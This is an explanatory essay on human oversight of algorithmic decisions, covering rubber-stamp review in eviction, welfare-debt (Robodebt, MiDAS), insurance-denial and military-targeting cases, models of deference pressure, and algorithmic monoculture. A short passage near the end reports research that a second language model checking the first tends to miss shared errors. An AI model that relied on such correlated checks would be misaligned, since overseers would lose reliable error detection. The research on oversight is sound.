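The computer scientist Reuben Binns makes a related argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), that individual justice is a reason to keep humans in the loop. *Individual justice* is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, and not simply generalise from other cases. An algorithm applies patterns or rules that existed before the case arose, while a human can notice that something nobody anticipated is relevant.

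Susienka has a similar complaint. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not "a report about people like me in certain limited respects". She also writes that probability gives us no information about any individual case, but this is an overstatement. If a treatment has worked for 95% of patients with the same tumour, a patient would be foolish to ignore that because she is unique.

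Human judges generalise too. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even decisions that look individual rely on generalisations about what certain facts usually indicate. A recruiter who is impressed by a candidate's firm answers in an interview relies on a belief about people who give firm answers. The bail judges who gave weight to race were also generalising about a group rather than attending to the individual.

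The remaining argument is that facts the software doesn't record should still be able to count. For example, a claimant who missed an appointment because her child had a fever should be able to explain this to someone who can take it into account. This is a strong reason to let people add facts and have a human consider them, but a weaker reason for a human to reconsider every case in which there is nothing to add. Letting people add facts also creates a fairness problem, because articulate people are better at getting exceptions, and officials may be more willing to believe those who resemble them.

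Conscience gives a more personal reason to judge. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". In Catholic teaching, the Catechism describes conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises the moral quality of a concrete act. On this understanding, someone who approves an eviction has to ask whether *this* eviction is right, and they can't answer that by pointing out that the software's recommendations are usually sound.

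A person may still conclude in good conscience that they should defer. A doctor who ignores better advice out of pride does something wrong, and she may decide that following the software is right for her patient. Catholic theologians argued for centuries about when a person may act on an expert's word. In the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal ridiculed Jesuits who held that a single learned author's opinion could make an action permissible. He worried that people would pick whichever authority was convenient, which is also a reason to be suspicious of an official who cites the software only when it suits him.

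Conscience matters most when someone objects to a decision on moral grounds. Suppose an officer agrees that a tenant will almost certainly miss more payments, but thinks it would be cruel to evict her the week after her husband's funeral. The override calculation doesn't apply here, because the officer isn't disputing the prediction. If nobody in the process can refuse on such grounds, the organisation has lost a moral check that a more accurate system wouldn't restore.

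### Can people author the policy and leave the cases to the system?

These arguments suggest a compromise in which people could decide when and why to rely on a system, then let it settle individual cases. Because an institution can be the author of a rule, this would keep human judgement where values are at stake. It would also avoid overrides that do more harm than good.

Suppose a hospital has software that reads chest X-rays. After a trial, the hospital decides that no radiologist will look at scans the software calls clear if the patient is an adult with no history of lung disease. Before we could call this policy the doctors' own, they would have to decide how many missed cancers they would accept to avoid one false alarm, and check that the software's threshold matches. They would need to know how accurate the software is on patients like theirs, including smaller groups whose results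 an overall figure might hide. They would also need to compare the software alone with their radiologists working alone and with their radiologists using the software, since any of the three might be best.

They would also have to decide in advance which cases still go to a person. A referring doctor who knows something unusual about a patient needs a way to ask for a human reading, and someone needs the authority to suspend the policy if the results get worse. Patients should know about the arrangement, because a hospital that lets them believe a radiologist examined their scan is claiming a judgement that nobody made.

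Bail shows how such a division could work, and why it would be better to make it openly. A legislature could decide what share of defendants to release, which is a question of values, and an algorithm could rank them by risk, which is mostly a question of fact. Recommendations already do some of this informally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, which would make sense if a judge who releases someone against advice expects more blame if the release goes badly. Whoever chose the score at which the recommendation changes from "release" to "detain" therefore helped decide how many people went to jail.

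Judges may also follow a policy unevenly if it is only advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Misconduct among defendants changed little. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended partly on the election date, a factor no legislature would write into a rule.

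The compromise gives up some things that matter. The hospital can tell a patient why it relies on the software for people like her, but perhaps not why the software called her scan clear. Nobody bore the moral weight of her case in Susienka's sense, because nobody considered it. The city would also lose the overrides of the best 10% of judges, unless it could identify those judges and let them keep overriding the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will be right everywhere, because much depends on how good the particular decision-makers are.

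Policies may also become harder to criticise when software applies them. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An official who has to stop a widow's payments may start to doubt the rule and tell her superiors. If software stops the payments, the people who wrote the rule may see only a monthly total. The people who write rules therefore need to review some individual cases regularly, even if they never change an outcome.

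The compromise suits decisions with an agreed aim, a measurable outcome and many similar cases, such as reading routine scans. It suits Susan's work only in part. Her company could sensibly adopt a rule rejecting applicants for a driving job without a licence. But it can't write a rule in advance for choosing between the specialist and the person who would hold the team together, unless it is willing to treat that choice as settled.

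Somebody also has to make the policy. At another hospital, the radiologists may have gradually stopped reading the scans that the software marks as clear, because they were busy and the software was nearly always right. Patients at both hospitals get the same reading from the same software, but at the second hospital nobody has decided how many missed cancers are acceptable.

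## How can a serious decision be reached with no human judgement in it?

The radiologists who gradually stopped reading scans all did the same job, so any of them could have noticed what was happening. Large organisations usually divide a decision among people who do different jobs and may never meet. A *decision pipeline* is a chain of steps, some automated and some human, that turns data into an action affecting someone. Each person in the chain can do their own part properly while assuming that somebody else considers whether the action is right.

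Suppose a housing association with 20,000 tenants uses software to help it decide whom to take to court over unpaid rent. One tenant, Dana, has done nothing wrong. The council pays her rent directly to the association as housing benefit, but the payment is ten weeks late, so her account shows a debt. A phone call to Dana or the council would clear this up.

### From a rent account to a court date

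The association wants to know which tenants won't pay what they owe. Nobody records that directly, so the data team trains a program to predict which accounts will be more than eight weeks in arrears. *Choosing what to predict* requires judging whether arrears are a good enough substitute, which they aren't in Dana's case.

People can easily make this choice without noticing. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, point out that analysts tend to use the objectives they already know. Asked for the best delivery routes, analysts minimise distance or time, and rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. In one case the paper retells, workers rejected an optimised scheme that rewarded them with money, the only reward the analysts had thought of, then accepted one that rewarded them with free time. Bellenguez and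 colleagues add that when analysts and decision-makers divide the responsibility, each may believe that an awkward issue is for the other to handle. The association's data team might expect housing officers to catch cases like Dana's, while the officers assume that the program already accounts for late benefits.

The program gives each account a probability, and *setting the threshold* means choosing how high it must be before the association acts. Somebody should weigh the harm of a needless court case against the lost rent. The association chooses 70% because that produces about 400 cases a month, the most its legal team can handle. This is a reasonable way to plan staffing, but nobody has considered how sure the association ought to be before it threatens someone's home.

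The next step is *filtering and ranking*, in which the software removes every account below the threshold and sorts the rest by the amount owed. This step requires a judgement about which differences between tenants matter. A tenant who has ignored six letters and a tenant whose council is late can owe the same sum, so they appear side by side on the list. The list omits tenants below the threshold, including some who could use help before a small debt grows.

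For each remaining case, the officer's screen shows a drafted court notice and the words "Recommended: start proceedings". To do anything else, the officer has to open another page and type a reason. The designer chose this default because most cases end in proceedings. But *presenting a default* also decides what happens to a tenant when nobody has an opinion about them, and the most common outcome isn't necessarily the right one in those cases.

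The manager receives all 400 cases on the last Friday of the month and has two hours for them, or 18 seconds each. She opens a dozen, finds the paperwork in order, selects the whole list and clicks "approve". This satisfies the procedure, which requires a manager's approval. *Approving in bulk* can involve judgement about the batch, such as whether it looks like last month's, but the manager can have judged Dana's case only if it was among the dozen she opened.

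*Triggering the action* needs no further click. The notices go out overnight, and the software files a claim with the court if a tenant doesn't respond within 14 days. Somebody should have considered why a tenant might not respond. Dana ignored the notice because the council had told her the money was coming.

Everyone involved followed the procedure, and the data team's prediction was accurate, since Dana's account was in arrears. Nobody considered whether Dana should face losing her home, but the association will tell the court that it decided she should.

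### Formal and real authority

Even without an algorithm, the person entitled to make a decision often doesn't control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

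In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among possible projects. Each can spend effort learning which projects are good, and each may prefer a different one. If the superior becomes informed, she picks her own favourite and her formal authority is real. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing for herself would probably lead to something worse. When the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*,

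chance that the subordinate's proposal decides = (1 − *E*) × *e*.

We can treat the housing manager's software as a subordinate that always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. The manager looked into 12 of 400 cases, so *E* is 3%. She has formal authority over all 400 cases, but the software's recommendation settles 97% of them.

Anything that keeps a superior uninformed shifts real authority to subordinates, and Aghion and Tirole discuss overload, urgent deadlines and the sharing of oversight among several superiors. They also mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A manager who first sees a case after the notice has been drafted is in much the same position.

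Rubber-stamping is rational in this model, because a superior who knows nothing about a case shouldn't overrule someone who does. The argument for deferring to an accurate system is similar. But the model assumes that the subordinate is a person who has investigated the project and wants something, so real authority always ends up with somebody, however far down the company it moves. When software makes the proposals, real authority passes to whatever determined them. In Dana's case, that was a convenient measure of arrears, a threshold chosen to suit the legal team's capacity, and a default chosen to save clicks. People made each of those choices to settle a technical or staffing question. So the person with formal authority over a serious decision can lose real authority over it without anyone who has considered the decision gaining it.

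### When disagreeing is costly

Unlike the housing manager, who didn't have time to form a view, other people form one and then set it aside because departing from a recommendation could get them into trouble. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this situation.

A decision-maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one. For a bail judge, detaining the defendant is safe and releasing them is risky. The judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and the algorithm has patterns from a large database that the judge lacks. Detaining someone who would have behaved well does harm *a*, and releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime does harm *b*. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree on both values. A judge who cares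 only about these harms should release a defendant when the probability of misconduct is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). If misconduct is four times as bad as a needless detention, she releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the judge bears if she releases someone *against* the recommendation and it goes badly. Newspapers might ask why she ignored the warning. When the algorithm recommends detention, her cutoff becomes

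*a* / (*a* + *b* + Δ).

With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and Δ = 5, the cutoff drops from 20% to 10%. Suppose that after considering everything, including the algorithm's warning, she thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct. By her own standards she should release him, but she detains him as the algorithm recommends, even though she has judged the case herself.

The recommendation therefore helps by giving the judge information, but harms by setting a default that carries a personal penalty for departing from it. The model's main result is that as this penalty rises, people follow the recommendation more and their decisions get worse, because their private knowledge has less effect. When the penalty is very high and the algorithm has much less information than the judge, she can do better with no recommendation. Without the penalty, a recommendation that she interprets correctly could never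 make her decisions worse on average.

The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure that a defendant will behave doesn't expect to incur the penalty, so she releases him whatever the algorithm recommends. As Δ grows without limit, she departs from the recommendation only when she is certain. But the uncertain cases are the ones in which we would most want her to use her judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers reduce how often the algorithm issues the recommendation that is risky to reject, and withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain.

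The model depends on the judge and the designer otherwise wanting the same thing. If they don't, pressure to follow the algorithm might improve decisions, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. A city whose judges mostly make worse decisions when they override the algorithm might even welcome a high Δ. But this would be a case for deference, and the city would be more honest to adopt deference as a policy than to frighten judges into it.

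#### Where the pressure comes from

The personal penalty can be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and someone who treats the recommendation as the starting point will feel a loss if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong. If losses count double, Δ equals *b* in the model, and our judge's cutoff falls to 1/9, or about 11%, even if nobody would criticise her.

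Institutions also give people reasons to follow the software. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she went against the hospital's software. A hiring manager can more easily justify hiring someone who turns out to be disappointing if every assessment was positive. The pressure also tends to push people toward caution, because needless caution is hard to detect. Nobody observes how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

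This helps to explain why many respondents in a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, doubted risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them. A score can protect them even if they don't believe it. A judge who detains someone rated high-risk has followed the approved process, and a judge who releases someone rated low-risk can share the blame if the decision turns out badly.

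Doctors who might be flagged for departing from a NarxCare score face a somewhat different pressure, because a flag can follow whether or not the prescription turns out well. McLaughlin and Spiess briefly consider a fixed penalty of this kind, *d*, for any departure from the safe recommendation. The cutoff is then (*a* − *d*)/(*a* + *b*), or zero if that is negative. Here *a* is the harm of needlessly leaving a patient in pain, and *b* is the harm of supplying drugs that the patient misuses. If *d* is half of *a*, the cutoff halves. If *d* is greater than *a*, meaning that the doctor fears the flag more than she minds leaving one patient in pain, she refuses the prescription even when she is *certain* that the patient needs it. She then follows the score whatever she thinks of the case, but an official record would show that a doctor reviewed the patient and agreed with the software.

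### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human judgement from hundreds of thousands of decisions using little more than division. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that it wasn't technically an AI system. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with records from the tax office. Those records showed how much an employer had paid someone over a period, but not in which fortnights they had earned it, so the scheme divided the total evenly across the period. If the fortnightly average was higher than the person had reported, and they didn't explain the difference, the scheme assigned them a debt.

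Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights she had no work and claimed Newstart, the unemployment payment at the time, correctly reporting zero income. If her employer listed her as employed for the whole year, averaging assigns her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* gives the rules from September 2017, which we can apply to the whole year for simplicity. A single adult without children received $538.80 a fortnight. They could earn $104 before losing anything, then lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar up to $254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. For an income of $1,000, the reduction is

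0.50 × $150 + 0.60 × $746 = $522.60,

which leaves an entitlement of only $16.20. She would therefore appear to have received $522.60 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $6,793.80. Her true debt is zero. In its early form, the scheme also added a 10% recovery fee automatically if a person never responded, which would have brought her bill to $7,473.18.

The mistake is to assume that people on benefits have steady earnings. A researcher who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

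#### What the officers used to do

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, describes how the process changed. Before the scheme, data-matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones and could use legal powers to get wage records from employers. For 2016–17, the department planned about 783,000 interventions. It stopped requesting records from employers and left recipients to find their own payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. If recipients didn't respond or gave incomplete information, the software filled the gaps with the average.

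In the old process, an average might make an officer suspicious, and the officer would investigate. The new process removed that investigation, and the officers' judgement with it, so the average became the answer unless the recipient disproved it.

During an interim phase from July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Glenn points out that every recipient who responded in that phase spoke to an officer who could listen to explanations and make judgements. The department underestimated how much this mattered when it moved the process online. The royal commission later found that the automated phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

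One complainant, Ms C, had studied in 2013 while working casually for several employers. She told the Ombudsman's office that she had reported her changing income as required. After she used the online system, it produced a debt of $4,386.09. The department asked her for payslips, which she found hard to get because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. A debt collector demanded the full amount while her request for a reassessment was still open. When somebody reassessed the case manually, the debt fell to $507.55. By then, she said, she had lost her job because of the stress.

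Glenn pointed out that the 20% error rate critics often attributed to the scheme at the time was the share of cases in which the department contacted someone and then raised no debt, and that this share was similar under the old manual process. The correction is fair, since a letter asking about a discrepancy isn't a mistake just because the recipient can explain it. The 20% figure therefore also doesn't measure how many of the debts themselves were false.

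The same inquiry was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department) at the time. By that standard, the woman's $6,793.80 debt would count as accurate if she never replied. The inquiry examined whether the software applied its rules correctly and whether people could use it, but those tests can't show whether a yearly average is evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

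According to Beach's (2026) Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million. It continued doing so despite legal advice that debts couldn't be based on income averaging alone and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting that method. In June 2026, the court approved a settlement with $475 million in compensation, after an earlier one of about $112 million in 2021.

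Ministers and officials exercised judgement over Robodebt when they chose the rule, and Beach calls them the scheme's "authors". But they judged a plan for finding overpayments, and nobody then judged whether Ms C owed $4,386.09. A legislature or department can sometimes write a rule and leave the individual cases to software, but here the department had no legal basis for the rule it applied. In one of its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. This would force someone to consider whether a rule is lawful before software applies it to thousands of people.

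### Michigan's fraud determinations

Unlike Robodebt, which generated claims that people owed money, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) generated findings of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, and until August 2015 the system could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without any employee reviewing the case.

Fraud requires intent, so distinguishing it from a mistake that led to an overpayment normally means hearing the person's explanation. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. If a claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system treated this as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent the questions. The penalty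 could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency's first review covered 22,427 automated findings and overturned 93% of them. When it completed a larger review in 2017, it reported results for two groups:

| How the agency had determined fraud | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
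| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over them.

The lower rate in the second group suggests that people helped, but we can't be sure how much, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even the lower rate is terrible. After the software had classified a discrepancy as probable fraud, an employee could take part in the case by checking that the records didn't match and that no answer had arrived, without asking whether the claimant had lied.

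### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. It checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. A doctor formally made every decision, but according to the report, the doctors signed off these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

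Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The average is a little misleading, because a doctor who approves fifty denials with one click may spend no time thinking about any of the patients.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and was used to pay doctors faster for routine, relatively inexpensive tests. It also said that the review didn't deny anybody care because it took place after treatment.

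Parts of this reply are reasonable. If a plan never covers a certain vitamin test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may learn nothing relevant by reading the file, and a rule that people have considered carefully could settle the claim. A patient who has already had a test also can't be refused it. But she can still receive an unexpected bill, and her file might show a second diagnosis that justified the test. If Cigna thought no medical judgement was needed, it could have told patients that a rule had rejected their claims, rather than using a doctor's signature, which suggests that a doctor considered them.

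Patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

### Who is at fault when there are only seconds per case?

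Like the pharmacist with ten seconds for each alert, a reviewer with a second or two per case can't examine the evidence, however sceptical they are. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, in which case whoever set the workload is responsible for the failure.

Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence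 sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Other writers have treated the reported approvals as a case of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that if the analysts didn't have enough time to verify the targets, the deaths resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

This seems right, and it matters in practice because an employer who decides the problem is bias will probably send reviewers on a training course, which won't give them any more time. Some evidence also suggests that haste and bias are separate problems. The ten-second countdown didn't make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, and the analysts in the Anthropic trial mostly followed their agent without any countdown.

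Overloading a manager can motivate her subordinates only if they are people. An employer might defend the practice by saying that every organisation overloads its managers, and Aghion and Tirole show that, in a sense, the best organisations always do. Their reason is that a busy superior interferes less, so her subordinates work harder to find good projects, knowing that she will probably accept what they propose. If the subordinate is a program, overloading the person above it loses the benefit of her judgement and gains no extra effort in return.

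The argument about workload doesn't excuse reviewers entirely. A doctor who signs thousands of denials knows that she isn't reading the files, and she could refuse or complain, though how much blame she deserves for staying silent is a further question. The argument also doesn't apply to every quick decision, since an experienced officer may need only a moment to see that a tenant has already paid. It depends on how long a competent person would need to notice that something was wrong. If checking why a tenant is in arrears takes ten minutes, the housing association's 400 cases would take about 67 hours, nearly two working weeks, but it gave its manager two hours. If it had given her two weeks and she had still approved the whole list in one morning, it would make sense to ask whether she trusted the software too much.

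## Why do systematic errors go unnoticed when reviewers defer?

A *systematic error* is a fault that recurs across cases of a certain kind, and the people who review those cases are often the first who could notice it. If the housing manager had refused to take Dana to court, the association would have learned little from that one case. But if officers had kept refusing cases because the council was late with housing benefit, the data team could have discovered that its program was treating the council's delays as the tenants' debts. When reviewers approve everything, tenants lose the chance of a fair decision and the association doesn't get the information it needs to repair the program.

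### Disagreement as a signal

At 400 cases a month, the association's software recommends about 10,000 court cases in two years. Suppose 400 of these recommendations are wrong. Half of the wrong ones fall among 9,500 ordinary tenants, and the other half fall in a group of only 500, whose rent the council pays. Reviewers who judge every case for themselves flag 60% of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. In the small group they flag

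0.60 × 200 + 0.05 × 300 = 135 cases, or 27%.

Among the other tenants they flag

0.60 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,300 = 585 cases, or 6.2%.

Nobody has to know which recommendations are wrong to see from these rates that something odd is happening to the 500.

If the reviewers judge only one case in ten and approve the others unread, the flag rates fall to 2.7% and 0.6%. The first is still more than four times the second, so an analyst who had all 10,000 cases and thought to compare these tenants with everyone else could still find the fault. But someone looking at a single month would see only about 20 tenants from the small group. Careful reviewers would flag five or six of them. Reviewers who skip most cases would flag about one every two months, and none in more than half of all months. Flags this rare look like chance, especially if nobody yet suspects this group rather than, say, younger tenants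 or the residents of one estate.

Meanwhile, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept rises from 92.8% to 99.3%. The software is right 96% of the time in both situations, but a director who saw the higher acceptance rate would probably take it as proof of quality.

Careful reviewers can make this year's decisions slightly worse while providing the best available evidence of where the software fails. Of their 720 flags, 480 are mistaken, so if every flag stopped a court case, the number of right decisions would fall from 9,600 to 9,360. By the test for useful overrides, the association would do better without these reviewers. But 120 of their 135 flags in the small group are correct, and those flags could lead somebody to fix the program. The association could keep that evidence and avoid most of the damage if a flag led to a second look instead of reversing the decision.

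### When reviewers make the same mistakes as the system

The calculation assumes that reviewers and the software make mistakes on different cases. Suppose instead that reviewers read every file but have adopted the program's assessments of the 500 tenants, so they flag wrong recommendations for this group no more often than right ones.

| What reviewers do | Flagged in the group of 500 | Flagged among the other 9,500 | Recommendations accepted |
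|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every case independently | 27% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| Judge one case in ten | 2.7% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Judge every case, but share the system's error about the group | 5% | 6.2% | 93.9% |

In the last row, the group with the serious fault looks slightly better than average. Collecting more cases wouldn't help, because the flags no longer contain any evidence of the fault.

People who defer to a system can learn its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to classify simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. Some participants received advice from a fictitious AI that was correct for 50 of 60 samples but always wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells. These participants made the same error after the advice stopped.

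*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) cites Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software and caseworkers each estimate the risk to a child. Eubanks found that caseworkers were tempted to adjust their estimates to match the software's. Anyone who later compared the two sets of estimates would find them in agreement, and could easily think that experienced caseworkers had confirmed the software's estimates.

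A warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students and found that those who knew about the risk of error acquired less of the AI's bias. But Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on subjects such as the death penalty, even when they were warned. Perhaps warnings work better when people can check the answer, as they can by looking at the cells again in the tissue task, than when they are writing about a subject like the death penalty and have nothing comparable to check.

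### Decisions that become evidence

Organisations often use past decisions to test software or train its next version. Zeiser's breast cancer network, for example, learned from the therapies doctors had chosen. If doctors start choosing therapies because the network recommends them, the next version will learn partly from the previous version's output.

Suppose every flag changed the decision, and the housing association trains a new program on its reviewers' final decisions. Careful reviewers would leave 95 wrong decisions among the 500 tenants: 80 errors they missed and 15 correct recommendations they wrongly changed. Reviewers who judged one case in ten would leave about 190, so the new program would be trained on the wrong answer in about 38% of these tenants' cases. If the association also tested the program against those decisions, the program would score better by repeating the old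 error than by correcting it.

A lender can avoid this loop by training its software on repayment records, which don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But it can observe repayment only for people who received a loan. Suppose its software wrongly treats seasonal workers as risky and approves only 50 of the 500 who apply, of whom 47 repay. The lender sees a repayment rate of 94%, which suggests that it selects seasonal workers well. Perhaps 420 of the 450 it refused would also have repaid, but the lender can't find out because it never lent to them. It therefore detects only its mistaken approvals. A loan officer who occasionally approved someone against the software's advice would supply some of the missing outcomes.

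#### Doctors who could have seen the error

Even when people can see outcomes, following a system may leave them with too little to compare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The doctors saw the outcome immediately after each decision. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

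The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, they answered 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The second of these ratings is almost exactly right, and the pattern of treatment may explain why. A typical doctor left about 13 "low" patients untreated and could see that few of them recovered. The same doctor left only about three "high" patients untreated, and so had little to compare with the many recoveries among the "high" patients who got the drug. By following the label, the doctors lost most of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

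In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its correct rating was zero. The doctors rated it 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, so they didn't notice that the labels were false or that the drug had no effect.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories to consult, and probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. That is a fair defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

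### Many institutions, one model

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can go to another hospital, and an applicant rejected by one firm can apply to the next. If the second institution decides differently, somebody may learn from that disagreement too. Such disagreements are less common under *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. All of the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than would happen by chance if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each got a positive recommendation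 from at least one, so the applicants rejected everywhere weren't unsuitable for every job. To reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer sees only one more low score among thousands. The employer might realise the mistake if the applicant did well at a rival, but not if the rivals' software has rejected them too.

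An earlier study, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share we would expect if the failures were independent. If three employers each reject half of all applicants and decide independently, we would expect all three to reject 12.5% of people. If the true figure is 25%, the ratio is 2. In the study's tests, training different systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model.

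Using different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, while the usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A single model can also be very consistent. The agent in the Anthropic trial made the same choices in 91% of runs.

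An organisation that doesn't trust its reviewers to pay attention might use a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues tested this and found that the checking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A second model may therefore miss the same errors as the first, as do the reviewers in the last row of the table, even though they read every file.

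#### Is monoculture really harmful?

Shared errors can outweigh a gain in accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would give it an independent opinion, which might favour a good candidate the first firm overlooked.

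Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, no matter how good human evaluators are, there is a better algorithm that two firms would both rationally adopt for hiring, even though both would do better on average if neither used it. This isn't true of every better algorithm, because one that is accurate enough will improve hiring even if everybody uses it.

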